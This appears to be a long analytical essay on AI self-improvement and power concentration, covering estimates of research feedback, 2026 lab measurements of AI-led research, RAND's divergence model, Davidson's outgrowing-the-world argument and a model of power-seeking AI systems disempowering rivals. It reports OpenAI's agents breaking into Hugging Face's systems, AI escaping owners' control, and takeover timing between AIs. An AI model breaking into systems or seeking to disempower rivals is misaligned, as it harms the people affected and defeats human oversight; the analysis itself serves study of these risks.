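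To estimate r, researchers compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the effort behind them has grown. Epoch AI's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures count only savings in computing power or data. Eth and Davidson raised their own estimate to between 1 and 4 because new abilities also matter and several kinds of improvement multiply each other.

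They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, a range that spans the threshold of 1, because the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year. Eth and Davidson called an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened, but said that nobody could be confident either way. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also found that estimates for three areas of AI straddled 1, and considered the data on both research effort and results very imperfect. Existing measurements of r are too imprecise to justify treating the explosion as certain or impossible.

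### Scarce chips, harder problems and human review

The main doubt is whether there would be enough chips for experiments. By one Epoch AI estimate, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A million automated researchers would have to wait for the same chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers might also catch design flaws before an experiment begins and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear.

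Small experiments help less if the best algorithms only work at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large models more than small ones. It illustrates an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithm quality. If computing power is fixed at 10, better algorithms raise capability only until their quality reaches 10, after which capability stays at 100. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found large-scale algorithms because they kept getting more chips. If so, researchers with a fixed supply might find algorithms that suit it, and the limit would be less severe.

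Ideas also become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. The value of r already reflects part of this effect, since a low r means that further improvements soon require much more research. But r can also fall as the loop runs. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no amount of research on that program can more than double its speed. And if two necessary steps take equal effort and AI removes almost all the effort from one, total effort falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress is fast on the parts of the work that AI can improve and then stalls on the rest. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check.

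A training run can take months, which would delay each new generation of models. Eth and Davidson think laboratories could gradually shorten the runs. With a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, for instance, a laboratory could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

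Human review also limits how much AI can speed up research. At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than employees can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so review has become the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if review takes up a quarter of a project's time, the project can go at most four times as fast, even if AI makes everything else instantaneous. A laboratory could remove this limit by dropping the review, but it would then understand less of what its systems were building.

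Companies can also choose to slow down. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, and Astra's share of the chips in the affected work fell by 59 percent within a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers moved most of that computing power to other models. The restriction delayed Astra, but the company's other work continued.

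### Faster progress for one laboratory or for all

Even if the loop accelerates, one laboratory need not end up far ahead of the others. Eth and Davidson's condition describes a single closed loop and has no term for rivals. They mention competition between actors only briefly, noting that rapid work on superhuman AI would suggest that one actor might pull far ahead at short notice.

The accelerating example extends to two laboratories. Suppose a second laboratory with the same chips automates its research two months after the first, and neither learns from the other. When the follower starts, the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's. Six months after the leader started, it is four times as good. A little over a month later it is 32 times as good, although the follower is still two months behind. In the fizzling example, the same delay never makes the leader's software more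 than twice as good.

Having fewer chips than the leader sets a follower back more than starting late does. A follower that starts on the same day as the leader with half the chips has half as many automated researchers, so each doubling of its software's quality takes twice as long. After a little over seven months, its software is four times as good as at the start, while the leader's is 256 times as good.

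The result is different if discoveries spread immediately. Both laboratories then always have the same software, and the one with half the chips gets half as much work out of it. Progress accelerates for both, but the leader's advantage stays at two to one. A forecaster who expects the loop to produce a single winner therefore needs to explain why discoveries will stay inside one laboratory.

A limit on how much software can improve would also help the follower. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden make the distance to that limit one of the main quantities in their model. If the limit is near, the leader soon stops improving, and a laboratory two months behind reaches the same level two months later. If the limit is far away, the leader could be many times more capable than the follower during those two months.

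The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether growth would be local in this sense, mostly in a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Both expected machine intelligence to make growth much faster. In a magazine article that year, Hanson had argued that the world economy had twice jumped to a far higher growth rate, first with farming and then with industry, and that another jump of similar size would take it from doubling about every 15 years to doubling within weeks. He expected much of the world to share in this growth. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could go from obscurity to overwhelming power within weeks or even hours.

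Hanson argued from the history of innovation that most progress comes from many small improvements by different people, and that a mind is useful mainly because of the large stock of knowledge it holds. He reasoned that one team could not gather all that knowledge alone, so it would have to trade with others, buy their tools and copy their methods, as firms and cities do. Industrial growth began in Britain, but other countries copied it within decades, and Hanson thought better communication and trade had made it easier to share the gains of each new era. A small team that outgrew the entire world economy would have no precedent.

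Yudkowsky replied that there was no precedent because nothing before had improved the thing that does the thinking. Human brains stayed much the same while tools and institutions improved, but an AI could redesign itself and use each better design to produce the next. He pointed to evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that dominates the planet, and concluded that a few deep insights might matter more than a large store of knowledge. He compared the loop to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one further fission and grows explosively if it causes slightly more. He expected the gains to stay within one project because AIs of different designs could not easily use each other's parts, while a single project could immediately share every improvement among its AI's copies.

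The condition on r resembles Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, but Hanson could accept it, since a whole economy can also pass such a threshold. They disagreed mainly about how freely the improvements would move between projects, and later events have supported each of them on different points.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human within days, without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple general method can work without the accumulated knowledge that Hanson considered essential. Hanson answered that success at a board game is weak evidence about a system that has to handle the variety of tasks in an economy. Language models have since acquired their abilities from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would have expected, but through a fairly general training method. Hanson has been more accurate so far about how ideas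 spread. Leading laboratories build models of similar design, and rivals match many of their results within months. Yudkowsky's argument would become stronger again if laboratories stopped publishing and let AI systems make most of their discoveries internally.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed measurement so far of AI's role in AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it would report how much of its research AI performs. Its index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and draws on internal records such as Slack messages. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of research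 that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude either led or worked closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, and it did none of the work fully autonomously.

The index has risen steeply, but it measures who does the work, not how fast the whole project moves. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work and did it instantly, and the rest took as long as before, research would in the simplest case take about a quarter less time, making it roughly 35 percent faster.

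Anthropic's estimates of its pace are lower than the index might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Outsiders cannot check this estimate directly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It noted that people surveyed about AI's effect on their own work find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates. It also objected that the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

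OpenAI claimed in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. Each researcher was also running more experiments, although the company's computing power had grown too.

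eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend a day on something that a person would have done in an hour, or would not have bothered to do. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still set the research priorities.

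Public tests also show fast progress on parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers from the papers' code and data about 20 percent of the time, and that fifteen months later they scored close to the maximum on the same test. It is much easier to check whether a system has reproduced a result than whether it has chosen a question worth asking.

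Cunningham and colleagues combined such evidence to estimate whether the loop could already sustain itself. Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI does all the research, when twice the software means twice the research effort. While people still do part of the work, better AI adds less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort, which corresponds to r;
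- how much research effort grows when models become more capable;
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

AI progress that speeds up AI research keeps accelerating on its own if the product of three quantities is above 1. The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to the inputs to research. One estimate puts it at about 1, because both have been roughly tripling every year. The second is how much each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index raises research effort. The third is how many points the index gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which the same estimate puts at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

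The best available figure is lower, at about 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the 9 percent comes from spreading that gain over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, and conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself. If the true gain was only twofold, the figure is a little over 4 percent.

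However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold could also easily be half or twice as high, since they set the first quantity at 1, in the middle of Eth and Davidson's uncertain range. Their list of things to measure is good, but their first estimate is rough.

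They also separate narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad abilities that make AI useful across an economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. A laboratory's algorithms could therefore improve at an accelerating pace while its systems remained mediocre at negotiation, manufacturing or military planning. Its lead in AI research would then give it little power over others.

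### Several laboratories at the same stage

OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports eleven days apart, and the gains they describe fall in the same months of 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Anthropic as one of several AI companies pursuing recursive self-improvement. The leading companies' models were also close in quality. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in the Arena ratings, a gap so small that voters would prefer the top company's answer only about 53 percent of the time.

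The gains at both companies count against the simplest version of the single-winner forecast, in which one laboratory discovers how to automate research while the others still work by hand. They probably have common causes, such as similar models, coding agents and growth in computing power. These would tend to bring other well-funded laboratories to the same point soon afterwards. But the two companies' figures are not comparable, so they cannot show which company is ahead or by how much.

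Those weeks could matter a great deal if the loop is above the threshold, where even a two-month delay can grow into a 32-fold difference in software, as in the extended example. Below the threshold, a small delay has only small effects. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between companies could become large gaps in capability and power. Near-simultaneous gains in 2026 therefore make several winners more likely if r is below 1 or if ideas keep spreading. They raise those odds much less if r is well above 1 and the laboratories keep their discoveries to themselves.

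The number of leading actors also depends on whether we count companies or states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, so their similar progress is not evidence about whether China could keep up with the United States. Chinese developers have far less computing power, and in the extended example a shortage of chips hurts a follower more than starting two months late. If they also lost access to American discoveries, there could be several leading companies but only one leading state.

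## Investment, deployment and hardware as sources of a widening lead

A country could also pull ahead of its rivals without AI that speeds up AI research. It could use AI across its economy, earn more than its rivals, spend part of the extra income on chips and data centres, and use those to run still more AI. In a mathematical model published by RAND in February 2026, Tobias Sytsma compares this feedback loop with the one in which AI improves AI.

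History gives little support to the idea of a lasting lead. Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors, as RAND's summary of the study notes. The study examines what would have to be true for AI to break this pattern. It counts a self-reinforcing lead as a decisive economic advantage only if no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. A leader only 10 percent richer can therefore have this advantage if the gap is widening by itself, while a leader five times richer does not have it if the gap is closing.

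### Two blocs and the gaps between them

The model has a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc of countries. Both produce a single good with capital and labour, and in both of them AI can replace human workers in every task. The model follows the gaps between them in four things:

- technology (Δx), or how much each unit of labour produces, whether human or AI;
- deployment (Δz), or how widely the bloc has put AI to work;
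- hardware (Δh), or how much AI its chips, data centres and power supply can run;
- capital (Δκ), or its other productive assets per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.1 means that the leader is about 10 percent ahead, 0.7 means about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is then a weighted sum, in which 0.3 is capital's share of income:

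Δy = 0.3·Δκ + 0.7·(Δx + Δz)

RAND runs the model under two assumptions about capital. If capital adjusts at once and costs the same in both blocs, the capital and income gaps both equal the combined technology and deployment gap, Δx + Δz. If capital builds up slowly, the income gap takes time to reach that size. For example, if technology and deployment together make the leader's workers twice as productive as the follower's, the leader at first earns about 1.6 times as much per person, and it approaches twice as much only as it adds factories and equipment.

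Three equations give the yearly change in the gaps for technology, deployment and hardware:

- dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)
- dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)
- dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Hardware enters the technology equation because a bloc gains experience only from AI that it can run. If the leader's deployment gap is larger than its hardware gap, the hardware gap limits how fast its technology lead grows. The deployment equation also has a penalty, τ, which applies only in that case.

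| Parameter | What it does | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Give the leader a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 a year, for 3 to 24 months | Chosen to include extreme cases |
| λx | Closes the technology gap through copying if negative, widens it through self-improving AI if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; estimates of a software intelligence explosion |
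| β | Turns wider deployment into better technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ | Turns better technology into wider deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| λz | Closes the deployment gap as markets fill up and the follower imitates | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| τ | Holds deployment back when hardware is short | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| μ | Turns extra income into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Cloud spending today, up to a wartime effort |
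| λh | Closes the hardware gap as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |

A negative λ works like radioactive decay. At −0.14, half of the gap disappears in about five years if nothing else acts on it.

### When a small lead grows by itself

Once the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. If hardware is plentiful as well, the technology and deployment gaps depend only on each other:

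- dΔx/dt = λx·Δx + β·Δz
- dΔz/dt = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

Suppose that both gaps grow at the same rate, g. Then (g − λx)·Δx = β·Δz and (g − λz)·Δz = ρ·Δx. Multiplying the two equations and cancelling the gaps leaves

(g − λx)·(g − λz) = β·ρ

This equation has two solutions for g, the eigenvalues of the system, and the lead widens if either is positive. RAND assumes that λz is always negative. If λx is positive, one solution is positive and the lead widens whatever the other parameters are. If λx is negative, one solution is positive only when β times ρ is greater than λx times λz. In this second case, deployment must turn a gain in technology into further technology faster than copying and saturated markets close the gaps. RAND calls this loop the development flywheel.

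One of the study's illustrative cases sets β and ρ at 0.9 and both λx and λz at −0.2. The product of β and ρ is 0.81, far above the threshold of 0.04, and the solutions are 0.7 and −1.1. If the leader starts about 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment, each gap grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles about once a year. The gaps are measured in logarithms, so each doubling squares the ratio of leader to follower. With fast capital, the leader's income would reach a hundred times the follower's after about four and a half years. Any difference between the technology gap and the deployment gap shrinks at a rate of 1.1 a year, which is the second solution.

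If β and ρ are 0.15 and nothing else changes, their product is 0.0225 and the solutions are −0.05 and −0.35. The lead closes, but slowly enough that an income advantage of 22 percent would still be about 8 percent after 20 years. With these values of λx and λz, the threshold for β and ρ is 0.2 each.

In the flywheel case, however, hardware would run short almost immediately. With the study's values for that case (μ at 0.1 and λh at −0.2), the hardware gap at first does not grow at all while the deployment gap does. Technology then improves only as fast as the leader adds hardware, and the leader adds hardware out of its extra income. With fast capital, the lead widens in this situation if

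β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

or if technology reinforces itself. RAND calls this the hardware-reinvestment loop. In the example, β times μ is 0.09 and the right-hand side is 0.02, so the lead still widens, but at a rate of about 0.15 a year. The same 10 percent head start, in technology and hardware, would now need about 18 years to become a hundredfold income gap. A shortage of hardware therefore slows the leader a great deal without saving the follower, which has less income from which to build its own.

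Slow capital also delays the result without reversing it. When hardware is plentiful, slow capital affects only how soon the technology and deployment gaps show up in income. When hardware is short, income also pays for the next round of hardware, which adds terms to the stability test. RAND still describes the same chain from income to hardware to deployment to technology.

### What 4,000 simulations show

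RAND ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, each time drawing parameters uniformly at random from the ranges in the table. It varied the length of the head start and the speed of capital, and counted how often the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. To open such a gap, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. If the leader then spent 10 percent of its income on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower's entire output over ten years.

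| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

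About a fifth of the runs converged regardless of the length of the head start. A longer head start made divergence more extreme, because the feedback had a larger initial gap to amplify, but it did not affect whether the feedback was strong enough to widen the gap.

The leader reached a hundredfold gap in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them, or 96 percent, λx was positive, meaning that better technology directly sped up the leader's further progress. Another 80 reached the gap through the hardware-reinvestment loop and two through the flywheel. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, according to RAND's summary, and the fastest runs took about three years.

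These shares partly reflect the ranges that RAND chose. The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so uniform sampling makes it positive in 62.5 percent of draws, or about 2,500 runs. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the remaining 1,500 or so. The 5 percent figure is more relevant if technology gaps close through copying, and the 78 percent figure if a software intelligence explosion stays inside one bloc. The overall figure of 51 percent averages the two using weights that no evidence supports.

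The top of the range also rests on a rough calculation. RAND used Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. It assumed that automated research would make this growth four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. It also assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speedup after others copy its advances. Multiplying 0.25, 0.5, 3 and 1.4 gives about 0.53, which RAND rounded down to 0.5.

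The product λx is the amount by which the logarithm of the leader's technological lead should grow each year, however large the lead already is. The model instead multiplies the logarithm of the existing lead by λx. The two calculations agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model makes the leader pull away too slowly when the lead is smaller than that, and too fast when it is larger. With λx at 0.5, 20 years of growth multiplies the logarithm of the lead by about 22,000, which no economy could match. Correcting the model would still leave the follower far behind at the top of the range, since a steady gain of 0.5 a year produces a hundredfold lead in technology in about nine years. RAND acknowledges that the model is linear, and that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but not grow without limit.

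A run can also meet the mathematical test for divergence with only a small gap. In runs where the gap widened without reaching a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's, which means it grew a little over one percentage point a year faster. A follower in that position might reasonably see the competition as still open, and two decades would leave time for the parameters themselves to change.

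The study's most original finding is that a lead can become extreme without self-reinforcing technology, even though ideas leak to the follower, but this rests on about 80 runs. The flywheel almost never appears by itself because of hardware shortages rather than weak feedback. If hardware were always plentiful, about 86 percent of draws with a negative λx would pass the flywheel test, since β and ρ average 0.5 while λx and λz are much smaller. How often the flywheel appears therefore depends on how scarce hardware would be and on two feedback strengths that nobody has measured.

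The growth differences in these runs appear consistent with an earlier growth model by the same author. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared economies in which AI agents do 90 percent or more of research and development with economies that use AI only as a tool. By 2045 the first group was growing at least 25 percentage points faster. But the difference would have to average about that much over 20 years to produce a hundredfold gap, and agreement between two models by one author is weak support for either.

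### Whether the follower can stop it

RAND also tested two policy packages to see whether the follower could still act once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Full-stack denial combines controls on advanced chips with limits on how fast the leader can turn income into hardware. In the model, it weakens β and μ, tightens the hardware limit and lowers λx and λh. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and platform restrictions. In the model, it weakens β and ρ and makes λz more negative.

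Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases, medium denial in 68 percent and weak denial in 30 percent. With self-reinforcing technology, even strong denial prevented the gap in only about 12 percent of cases and, when it failed, delayed it by little more than a year on average. Strong containment prevented the gap in 19 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology and in fewer than 1 percent with it.

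The contrast between 12 and 93 percent comes largely from the size of the assumed policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. This makes λx negative and removes the explosion if λx starts at 0.03, but hardly matters if it starts at 0.3. Positive values of λx run up to 0.5, so the strongest policy can reverse the sign in only about an eighth of that range, which is close to the 12 percent in the simulations. RAND had no evidence on how much chip controls would lower λx. A policy that lowered λx by 0.2 would look far more effective.

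RAND concludes from these tests that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The simulations with self-reinforcing technology support this, since strong denial that began at a smaller gap averted the hundredfold outcome about 25 percent of the time. Without self-reinforcing technology, strength mattered a great deal at the fivefold mark, and strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. These percentages come from the same 80 or so runs, so the figure for medium denial has a margin of error of about ten points.

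A follower may be unable to use these policies. In the model, it has a fifth of the leader's income by the time it can act. To restrict the leader's access to chips, it would need to control part of the leader's supply chain, such as a machine or material that the leader could not easily make itself. Today, mainly the United States and its allies can impose such controls, and the United States is ahead in AI. If the leader used the same policies, they would speed up divergence.

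### What the model leaves out

The most important simplification RAND lists is that AI fully replaces human labour, so a bloc can keep adding AI workers without diminishing returns. In an appendix, RAND relaxes this assumption and finds that extra deployment adds less to output as long as humans remain important, which weakens every feedback that passes through deployment. A decisive advantage is still possible, but its timing would change. RAND did not repeat the simulations under the new assumption.

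The model also assumes that every deployed AI system works reliably and stays under its owner's control. A bloc whose AI escaped that control would still count as a successful leader in the simulations. The model tracks income, not military power. It includes only two blocs, with no alliances and no trade between them. A third country that sold chips to the follower, or joined it once the leader became threatening, could close a gap that is permanent in the model. Because the model starts with two blocs, it also cannot show whether the world would form two blocs in the first place.

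The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that use of Anthropic's Claude models, relative to population, rises strongly with national income. Singapore uses Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, and Canada 2.9 times. After adjusting for the kinds of task, people in countries with higher use less often hand whole tasks to the AI and more often work through tasks with it. The report warns that if AI raises productivity more where people use it more, rich countries may pull further ahead of poorer ones, reversing the convergence of recent decades.

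That pattern fits the idea that income leads to deployment, but it cannot show that deployment then improves AI, as β requires. A company that sells worldwide learns from its foreign customers, so use in one country may improve another country's technology. The use of one American company's models is also a poor measure of AI use in China, where people mostly use Chinese models. RAND suggests that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

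### One country outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from simpler assumptions in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. He sets aside military responses, including whether nuclear weapons would let a much poorer country refuse the leader's demands.

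Today economies grow roughly exponentially. Two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AI able to do all mental and physical work would change this, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy grew. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

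His charts use an equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If one country starts with an output of 3 and initially grows at 3 percent a year, while another starts with an output of 2 and initially grows at 2 percent, their outputs are 30 and 5 after 30 years, and 300 and about 6 after 33 years. The equation makes output infinite after a finite time, so it can describe reality only up to some limit, but the argument works without infinite growth. At 3 percent growth, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path and output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large.

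The calculation depends on the lead staying at 14 years. As in Kokotajlo's corrected model, this requires each country to advance mainly on its own resources. But countries share resources through trade and the spread of technology, which are the subject of Davidson's main objections to his own argument.

Because countries trade, the competition is between blocs rather than single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while the rest of the world kept trading, the rest would be three times as large and would grow faster. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and an eightfold rise relative to everyone else would give the United States about 72 percent, or China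 about two-thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain took 400 years and started from a tiny share. It is easier to imagine a bloc with more than half of world output, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce slightly more than that between them.

No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that cut itself off from trade would have to rebuild supply chains from scratch. Davidson answers that a temporary loss might be worth it. If a break in trade reduced everyone's output to a third, a country with 60 percent of the world economy would still have 60 percent and be on course to outgrow the rest. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms.

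Davidson finds the spread of technology a harder objection to answer. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology, because they would earn more by selling AI to factories around the world than by holding it back. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might direct the construction of advanced robots in Germany, which would then build more robots there. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports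 against authoritarian states. He also considers the possibility that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI systems to run the economy.

The members of a winning bloc might also fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country has a government to stop its parts from breaking away.

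### How fast followers could copy

Kokotajlo disputed the point about copying in the replies to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong. He extended his earlier point about leaks and spying to products that rivals buy and take apart, arguing that if the leader's economy advanced at 100 times the normal pace, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to understand a new machine, and it would be obsolete before they finished. Davidson answered that copying should speed up along with invention, because engineers in other countries would also have AI help, and starting from a finished product is easier than starting from nothing.

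Kokotajlo and Davidson found that they were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had in mind one country with superintelligent AI and others without anything comparable for months or years. Davidson imagined followers that could buy the leader's AI or use a slightly worse one. Davidson accepted that if an intelligence explosion went as fast as in Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario, a lead of six months might leave a follower's AI too weak to copy the leader in time. He still expected AI progress to slow eventually, after which a follower such as Germany would get AI about as good as the leader's. If the build-up of robots and factories took many more years, Germany could then catch up. Kokotajlo expected the build-up to overlap with the explosion and to be largely decided within those six months.

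RAND's model implicitly limits how quickly copying can close the technology gap. In the runs where the gap closes, λx is never more negative than −0.30, so copying alone takes at least 2.3 years to halve it. RAND based that limit on how quickly research lost its value in the past. If AI speeds up copying, as Davidson expects, RAND's range of values leaves out the conditions most favourable to the follower.

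Existing companies could also limit the leader's gains. The Dutch firm ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. A leader in AI would want to work with ASML rather than redevelop its expertise, and ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the follower. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy the company, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to build the same machines. Davidson thought going around ASML would take many months, which might use up the lead.

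### A single company, and resources in space

Davidson considers it unlikely, but not absurd, that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and, before losing it, would have to own more productive equipment than everyone else combined. He estimates the world's stock at about 400 trillion dollars. If the company started with one trillion dollars' worth of self-replicating machines and kept its monopoly for nine months, the machines would have to double every month, which would give it 512 trillion. If they doubled once a year, which is his estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would have only about 1.7 trillion after nine months.

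He later decided that the estimate should start after a software intelligence explosion, when better AI might design machines that multiply faster. This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he said he would still bet against it. A company is better able than a country to refuse sales that would help its rivals, but it would also need its government to stand aside while it acquired an industrial base with obvious military uses.

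A country that had outgrown the rest might not stay ahead, because it would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. Davidson answers that the leader could use its temporary lead to claim resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space, since only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's energy, its advantage would no longer depend on better technology. Whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly everything depends on how large an advantage comes from arriving first, which Davidson leaves open.

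## Whether a leader can strike before others can defend

A country that outgrew the rest of the world would leave its rivals intact, though relatively poor. A leader with a much smaller advantage might disable its rivals before they could defend themselves. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this contest between AI systems. The paper appears to have remained a draft, since the Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists it without a journal but names one for another paper by the same two philosophers.

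### Four times and one inequality

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AI systems that have general abilities, plan strategically and seek power. They define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers any rival with no defence ready. The first such system attacks as soon as it can, to stop any other from becoming strong enough to interfere with its plans. The next one expects this and prepares a defence.

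The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own goals and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It can end well before the AI becomes superintelligent.
- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack once its takeoff is over.
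- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs to plan and complete a defence once its takeoff is over.

If the clock starts when the first AI's takeoff begins, that AI can attack at TT + AT. The second AI starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The attack comes first if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the rule that one AI wins when

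AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 15. If the follower is 30 days behind the leader, the leader wins even if the defence is instantaneous. If the follower is three days behind, its defence is ready on day 18, two days before the attack. A follower therefore survives only if it can defend faster than the leader can attack, by a margin larger than the lag.

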